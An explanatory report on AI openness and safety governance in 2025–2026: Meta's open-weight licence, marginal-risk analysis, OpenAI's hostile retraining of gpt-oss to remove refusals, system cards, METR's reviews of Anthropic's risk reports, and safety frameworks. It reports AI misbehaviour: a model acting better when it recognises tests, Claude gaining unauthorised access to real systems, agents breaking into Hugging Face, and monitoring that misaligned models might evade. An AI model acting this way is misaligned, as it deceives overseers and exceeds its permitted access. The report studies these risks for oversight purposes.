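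The condition now lets Meta ask cloud companies for a share of what they earn from its work, which addresses the weakness in the 2024 argument. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such condition, so its models are simpler for cloud companies to adopt.

Lambert notes that Meta's terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it. He is unsure whether developers can safely train on those outputs, though Financial Express reports that they may distil smaller models from it. Either way, Meta is setting conditions on learning from its model two months after Zuckerberg defended the freedom to learn from any model.

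The licence alone would disqualify Muse Spark Open as open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, requires that anyone be free to use, study, change and share the software for any purpose. Jasser (2026), in *'Open-Washing' Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, explains that since 2024 the Initiative's definition for AI has also required the complete training code and enough detail about the data to recreate the system. Muse Spark Open meets neither requirement, since Meta restricts its use and withholds those details. Earlier Llama licences fell short too. The Llama 4 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, deny people and companies based in the European Union rights to models that handle images as well as text.

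Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence's finer points and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He still thinks the licence is an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back users, since Western developers have tended to prefer a Western model to a Chinese one of similar size and ability.

### Is openness a strategy for companies that are behind?

A common explanation for why Meta changed course is that companies publish weights when they are behind their competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Other cases fit this explanation. Meta was behind OpenAI when it opened Llama, Moonshot opened its models after a closed one failed, and the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

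But Meta was also behind in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark's weights private. Wang said that the model was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models". By early September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta still went on to publish the weights of 1.2. If falling behind were enough to make a company open its models, Meta should have done the reverse. However, Meta had promised the release in August, before it could be sure how 1.3 would rank.

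Safety probably does not fully explain Meta's timing in 2026 either. Meta withheld the first Muse Spark partly over biological risk and published a later version six months afterwards. Extra safety training may explain the change, and Lambert thinks it lowered the model's score on the Intelligence Index by only about one point. But Zuckerberg had already named competition as a reason for caution in 2025.

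The evidence better fits a narrower rule, that Meta publishes a model when it expects to gain more from other people's use of it than it could earn by keeping it exclusive. In 2023 Meta had no AI product to protect, so it could publish its best model. By late 2026 it had a paid API and a stronger model to sell through it, so it published an older model and asked large hosts to negotiate. OpenAI did much the same when it published gpt-oss and kept GPT-5 exclusive.

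None of this proves that Zuckerberg is insincere about his principle. In his essay he says the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and Meta does offer Muse Wonder to customers. But Meta sets the terms of use and can change them, which leaves much of the power with the company, where he said in 2024 it should not be. If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights while people would still pay for access, that would be much better evidence of his sincerity, because Meta would be giving up something it could sell.

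## How can the risk of releasing weights be judged?

The main method for judging a release of weights is to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with the weights that they couldn't already do without them. Another approach is to test how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Both approaches are useful for judging a single model, but they are less reliable for a long series of releases, each of which may add only a little risk.

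### What a developer gives up

A developer cannot take back weights it has published. It can ask download sites to remove the files, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. The developer also cannot see how people use the model on their own computers. Hosting companies know which models their customers run and could help watch for misuse, but criminals can avoid those companies.

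Further training can also undo a model's safety training. Customers who train a closed model through a company's API can cause a similar problem, but the company can close their accounts.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) weighs these losses against the benefits of open weights. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and can do work that a closed model's filters would block, such as simulating online behavior that includes abuse. Hospitals and banks can use a model without sending confidential records to its developer. Open weights also let more people decide what a model should refuse to do, and make it less likely that thousands of products share the faults of one company's model.

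The benefits of open weights are limited. Weights alone do not show where a model's biases came from, because that requires the training data. Developers of open models usually cannot learn from users' conversations, as developers of closed models do. Open weights also do little to reduce a few companies' control over the supply of chips. The paper describes these drawbacks plainly, although several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

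### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security. An assessor first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The assessor then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences exist. Next, the assessor gathers any evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences, and estimates how easily people could build new defences. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

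Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals with little training make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies' computers, and 20 succeed. Tests suggest that a new open-weight model would raise the success rate from 2% to 6%, giving 60 break-ins. But companies could use the same model to improve their defences, which would stop a third of those. That leaves 40 break-ins a year, so the release would add 20.

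Suppose another laboratory has already published a model almost as good, which gives the criminals a success rate of 5.4%. After the same improvement in defences, 36 of the 54 break-ins would still succeed, so the new release would add only four successful break-ins.

| Break-ins a year (invented numbers) | No comparable weights public | Comparable weights already public |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new release | 20 | 36 |
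| With the new release | 40 | 40 |
| Added by the new release | 20 | 4 |

The new model is equally dangerous in both cases, but withholding it prevents much less harm in the second. The result is also sensitive to errors in the tests. If the true success rate with the new model could be anywhere from 4% to 9%, the release would add 7 to 40 break-ins in the first case. Nobody could reliably measure a difference of four break-ins with errors that large.

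An assessor can also compare the risk of publishing the weights with the risk of offering the same model through an API. The difference depends on how good the API's safeguards are, because filters that are easy to bypass would prevent little of the harm.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this and defenders could use the same tools. They judged the added risk to be substantial for fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, had already caused clear harm, and could run on a phone. The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. Those studies may still be right about the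 danger, but they did not show how much of it open models added.

The judgement about software flaws now looks wrong. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding flaws that Anthropic gave it to defenders first, an advantage they would have lost at once if Anthropic had published the weights.

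### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after retraining the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore played the role of the attacker. They imagined a skilled group with a computing budget of at least a million dollars that could retrain gpt-oss-120b but not build a similar model from scratch.

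The OpenAI team first trained a copy of its model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. The team then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to web search, and another to do the same in computer hacking, using puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

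The models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, which have open weights, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The retrained biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests and found it about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web search. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

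Training the models to hack barely helped. No version could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. The models mostly failed because they managed time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and extra hacking practice did little to fix these problems. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of software might manage that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

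OpenAI cut some of the biology data used to pretrain gpt-oss by about half, hoping to make the model safer. The cut had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same data removed.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so the study probably overstates how much capability gpt-oss added beyond theirs. But it may understate what gpt-oss could do, because the team used fairly small datasets and simple tools. A determined attacker could also take more time than a company preparing a launch.

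OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and that SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead. While OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba and Moonshot released new models. OpenAI tested those too and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. As in the invented example, the baseline had risen, although gpt-oss was no safer than before.

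### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attacker stronger. It also built a new test from procedures that scientists had used themselves but were not available online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. An older test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

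These changes improved how OpenAI measured danger but did not address whether it should publish the model. METR (2025) says that OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR to assess the merits of the release. OpenAI also did not ask about an honest company, such as a biology start-up, that might retrain the model heavily and publish the result for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

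The main disagreement was over the definition of "High". METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for it. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers therefore know that OpenAI considered gpt-oss below the thresholds, but they cannot check how far below or whether the thresholds were sensible.

### Meta's criteria for Muse Spark Open

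Meta said it derived its release criteria for Muse Spark Open from its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Mint (2026) reported. The framework sorts models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe before any safeguards are applied. A model counts as "high" risk if releasing it could substantially help someone carry out, for example, a biological attack or a cyberattack with large-scale casualties. Meta may release such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

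Meta uses tougher tests for models with open weights. It assumes that attackers can continue training the model, so its staff must train it in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. In cybersecurity, they begin with simple hacking puzzles. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta considers the risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, it blocks the release until the model has taken harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network without setting off alarms.

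Refusals also count towards the decision. For a model above the moderate level, Meta gives the example of a biology test on which at least 80% of responses must be safe, or 40% when people use known tricks to get around the safeguards. Such scores are useful for judging a chatbot on Meta's own servers, but much less useful for published weights, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing.

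This makes the approval of Muse Spark Open hard to interpret. In April, Meta (2026) judged that layered safeguards made the first Muse Spark acceptable to release in its own app. In July, Meta (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high level before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and that safeguards lowered it to moderate or below. The weights Meta published in October are from version 1.2. Filters on Meta's servers don't apply to a downloaded copy, so Meta needed another reason to consider that version safe enough.

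The model's extra safety training may have survived Meta's own attempts to undo it, which would be an important technical advance. Meta may instead have concluded that the model was less capable in dangerous subjects than version 1.1, which would be surprising for a newer model. The best evidence for the decision would be the model's scores after hostile retraining, compared with those of open-weight models already public.

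### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, defenders have until an open-weight model catches up to prepare. The research group Epoch AI regularly measures this lag. In October 2025, it put the lag at three months on an index that combines many tests. By May 2026, it put the average since January at four months.

The lag is longer in some areas. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

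Estimates vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models for a public test, sometimes by accident when its questions end up in the training data. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks, and the shortest estimates probably understate the lag. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro may also be too low.

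Even by the longer estimates, open models are only six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, one could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by March or April 2027, though the lag is an average and a particular release could come earlier or later. Hospitals and water companies often take longer than seven months to replace old equipment.

### When small increases add up

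The most serious objection to marginal analysis is that each release can seem harmless compared with the previous one while the total risk keeps rising. In the invented example, the new model added only four break-ins a year. If ten more laboratories each published a model that added another four, the total would rise from 40 to 80, compared with 20 before any open models.

Wallace and colleagues likewise advise developers to consider absolute risk in addition to the risk each release adds, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one clearly raising the risk. The same problem had arisen with GPT-2 in 2019. Each release also changes the baseline against which other laboratories judge their own models. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, they could count it among the models that attackers already had.

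Defenders of marginal analysis can reply that withholding one more model would not remove those already released. That is true of a laboratory acting alone, but Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose as if for the whole field applies here too. A new model may also be more useful to an attacker than an old one with the same test score, because it may be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or less likely to produce made-up facts.

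One remedy is to measure risk against a fixed baseline. Meta's framework covers catastrophes that people could not cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's release does not make the next model look safer. But once other laboratories have published models above the limit, a laboratory that respects it gives up the benefits of openness while preventing little harm.

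That trade-off is justified for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people. For fraud and most ordinary hacking, the marginal comparison is a reasonable guide, because people can recover from many of the losses and improve their defences, provided that somebody also tracks the total risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it cannot settle a release decision alone.

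For gpt-oss, OpenAI tested both whether the retrained model reached a set danger threshold and whether it went beyond what other open models could do. The first test protects against a gradual rise in risk only if the threshold stays the same. In October 2025, METR was still asking OpenAI to publish its thresholds. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the thresholds had changed.

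## What do laboratories disclose about their models?

Laboratories describe their models mainly in system cards, which they usually publish when they release a model. Since 2025 Anthropic has also published risk reports, which cover models that only its own staff use. In these documents, the companies disclose a good deal about tests and safeguards but much less about training data and computing power. Readers mostly cannot check a company's test results themselves, so evaluators who can see internal evidence have become more important.

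### From model cards to risk reports

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. These were documents of a page or two in which developers would state what a model was for, what data it had learned from and how well it worked for different groups of people. An average can hide serious failures for some groups, as Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had found the year before when they tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

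A short model card suits a program with one use, but a chatbot has many, and its behaviour depends on filters and instructions as well as its weights. OpenAI therefore began publishing longer "system cards", which covered both the model and its safeguards, for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic also uses the term "system card", while Google still uses "model card".

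A system card describes a model around the time of its release, but a laboratory may have used the model for months by then. In October 2025, Anthropic tried a different kind of document, which assessed the risk that its deployed models might act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner, et al., 2025) rated this risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

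By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report had grown to 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic assessed three dangers: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also admitted to several mistakes, which the blogger thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including two that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In the other, training put considerable pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well rather than showing what it is doing.

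### What a reader can check in a system card

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment, general capabilities and people's impressions of the model.

General capabilities are the easiest to check, because many benchmarks are public and anyone with access to a model can rerun them. In April, however, only Anthropic and the organisations it had chosen could use Mythos Preview. Benchmark scores also don't show whether similar questions were in the training data, and Anthropic does not publish that data.

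Partners in Project Glasswing could check the cybersecurity results against their own code, but most other readers could not. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi says he took Anthropic's word for the model's abilities. He reasoned that the company had publicly shown enough bugs, and won the cooperation of enough large companies, that a false claim would soon have backfired. This is a good reason to believe the model was dangerous, but it does not show how dangerous.

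The part on dangerous capabilities describes which kinds of tests Anthropic ran and what it concluded. Some of the biology questions have to stay private, so readers cannot judge how hard they are. The impressions give some idea of what the model is like to work with, but nobody can verify them.

Alignment results are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic can report how often a model lied or exceeded its instructions in a test, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic reported this problem in an earlier system card. Sonnet 4.5 openly showed that it suspected a test about 13% of the time, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal features associated with that suspicion, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved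 more, though it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not rule out test awareness as a partial explanation for the model's low rate of deception, a caveat few readers could have worked out from the scores alone.

A frank system card also does not guarantee a careful release, because the people who write it can describe a problem accurately without having the power to delay the launch. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, resigned in 2026. He wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

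### Late and missing documents

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a model card. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. The card did not mention the results of tests under Google's safety framework.

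OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was available only through the API at first, and OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models.

OpenAI's explanation is better than Google's, because a model weaker than its predecessors is less likely to bring new dangers. But a weaker model can still have new faults, and developers were going to build products on this one. Google's explanation is hard to accept, because people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro and calling it experimental did not change its risks to them. Both companies were also free to decide which releases required disclosure, though laws in California and the European Union have since limited that freedom.

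### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton has tried to measure disclosure across the industry since 2023. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. For example, one original indicator was whether the company disclosed the wages it paid for data labour.

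Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how the scoring works. One indicator covers how a developer acquired its training data. Anthropic earned the point with a passage in its Claude 4 system card that listed public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data that Anthropic had generated itself. The passage does not specify which books or websites Anthropic used, or how much of each. A company can therefore score highly by addressing many subjects without disclosing enough for outsiders to rebuild its model.

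| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In 2023 the best transparency scores ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100 and the lowest was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues had gathered the information for those scores from public sources. When they repeated the exercise six months later, they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had not published before. Part of the rise in the average score to 58 therefore came from the change in method, but the new facts did become public, which was the purpose of the index.

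The later fall is harder to measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* added new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and new indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring. It was the first edition to change the original questions, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The new companies cannot fully explain the fall, because Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31. But Meta was answering different questions in 2025, so its lower score does not show that it disclosed half as much.

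Comparisons within one year are safer. According to Stanford University (2025), IBM scored highest in 2025, and the 13 companies fell into three groups, with averages of around 75, 35 and 15. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people used their models and the models' effects on society. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, on average, the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for data, labour and computing as the other nine. Business customers probably ask where the data came from because they could face lawsuits over it. A company can evidently disclose more and still sell its models, although none of the laboratories competing for the strongest model depends on business customers alone.

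### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The index counts what companies disclose, but it doesn't show whether their conclusions are right. METR has examined several of Anthropic's. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic also argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the model posed very little risk through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this argument did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

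Anthropic made a much more elaborate case in August, when its strongest models were Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it called Model 2. Its *Risk Report* (2026) first argued that these models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argued that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would cause little harm, that severe misalignment the company had missed was very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably stop much of whatever harm remained.

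Anthropic considered hidden misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely", although two of its four reasons, taken alone, made this only "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of weak evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and that a sound model is four times as likely as a misaligned one to pass a certain test. Passing that test lowers the chance of misalignment to about 10%, and passing a second, independent test of the same quality lowers it to about 3%. But if a misaligned model that fools the first test would always fool the second, the chance stays at about 10% after both. Anthropic acknowledged a problem of this kind in the report's limitations, where it said that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

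METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

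These judgements are compatible. A weak model may be safe whatever its aims, so an evaluator can judge that the danger is low without knowing whether the model is aligned. But this gives less reason for confidence as models improve. For a more capable successor, Anthropic would need better evidence about the model's aims, or safeguards that would work even if those aims were bad.

METR had also read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving them out, since describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade those monitors. The public version still gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if every statement in it was true.

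Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they did not search Anthropic's systems for problems the company had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions while Anthropic examined the text.

### The missing evidence on faster research

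METR saw far more for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October, it examined scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, internal surveys, and data on what the company spent running agents. It also held about 15 interviews. It then sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

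The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

Readers can still see how uncertain the main estimate is. The 1.9-fold speed-up METR measured on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. METR gave very little weight to informal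 polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had reported in the system card for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models. Someone who follows only public releases will therefore learn of an acceleration late.

Readers cannot check METR's forecast because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR found no shortage of computing, data or new methods that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months. But it said that it was not confident in this assessment, and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detail. A forecast this uncertain would benefit most from having other experts review the evidence.

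Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

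McCandlish's argument against publishing the evidence is reasonable, but it does not justify showing the evidence to only one outside group. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full report in confidence. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report.

METR also used what it had learned to check the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

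### Evaluators inside the company

Outside scrutiny can uncover problems before an evaluator publishes anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling material for the evaluator METR, it found a fourth case in transcripts its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

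In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. On October 15 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. These terms are much better than those METR had for its two autumn assessments.

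| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact anything, but redacted nothing |
| Research speed-up, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not public, and removed most of the strongest evidence |
| Embedded access, announced in October 2026 | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over findings, and only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public |

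The November assessment came out three weeks after the announcement, but McCandlish said it had begun well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. So neither assessment shows how Anthropic will behave under the new terms. On December 5, METR's home page still featured the November assessment, next to a brief investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The embedded team does not appear to have published a full assessment of Anthropic yet.

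How much METR can publish will depend largely on how narrow the permitted redactions are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples. Redactions limited to those categories would have let METR publish much of what it had to leave out in November. But in its October announcement Anthropic also described information about computing and training as too commercially sensitive to share publicly, and METR's evidence on the speed-up was largely of that kind. The ban on seeing the architecture could matter too, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears in text that people can monitor.

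Anthropic plans to give evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

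Anthropic has compared the scheme to banking, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, whereas banks cannot choose their regulators or send them away. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company, but METR still relies on AI companies for access to models and for free use of them in its research. A promise not to veto findings is less valuable if an evaluator has to worry about losing access after a harsh report.

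OpenAI has promised a similar approach. It has also signed a White House agreement to undergo independent evaluations, as have Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has already had access to internal models at four companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, and it argues for regular assessments of a whole company. These would also cover the months in which a laboratory uses a model before releasing it.

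In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that better access is enough. She argues that companies make few standard safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Unlike an accountant checking a company's books against accepted rules, an evaluator of frontier models still has to use judgement, which other researchers cannot correct or learn from without seeing the evidence.

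## What do safety frameworks commit a laboratory to, and have the commitments held?

A safety framework is a company's published promise to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to have safeguards ready before it uses or releases a model with those abilities. The laboratories have kept many of their promises to publish and to test, but some have loosened their promises to stop when safeguards are missing. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival did, and in 2026, Anthropic replaced its general pledge to pause with a much narrower one.

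### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Under a safety framework, a company first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Staff then test each new model for that ability. Models keep improving between tests, so Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert level below each main threshold, and the company more closely examines any model that reaches it.

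If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds protections. It uses filters and account checks to limit misuse by customers, and tighter computer security to make the model's weights harder to steal. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), described such commitments as conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still accept this rule, because the company pays for the most expensive safeguards only when it needs them.

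### Four frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's most recent full statement of its thresholds. When OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026, it called the 2025 document the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the *Preparedness Framework* with the current texts from the other three companies.

| Company and date | Risks covered | Do training and internal use count? | Who decides? | Can a rival's conduct relax the rule? |
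|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in sensitive roles; automated research | Risk reports cover the most capable internal models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, and the firmest pledges to delay depend on rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Some internal agents count, and development counts at the "critical" level | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Yes, after a public announcement |
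| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated research and misalignment | High-risk internal use counts for automated research and misalignment, but not for misuse | An "appropriate governance function" | Yes, for both release and security |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; loss of control | Development counts at the "critical" level, and Meta assesses internal use regularly | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The thresholds use a baseline without general-purpose AI |

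In its best-known act of caution in 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Its safety framework has no threshold for hacking, so the framework did not require this decision.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objects that OpenAI's approach applies only to dangers that someone has named and can measure. Meta uses similar criteria, including that a harm must be plausible and either immediate or irreversible. These limits give testers something definite to look for, but they exclude harms that build up slowly, which Meta says it handles elsewhere.

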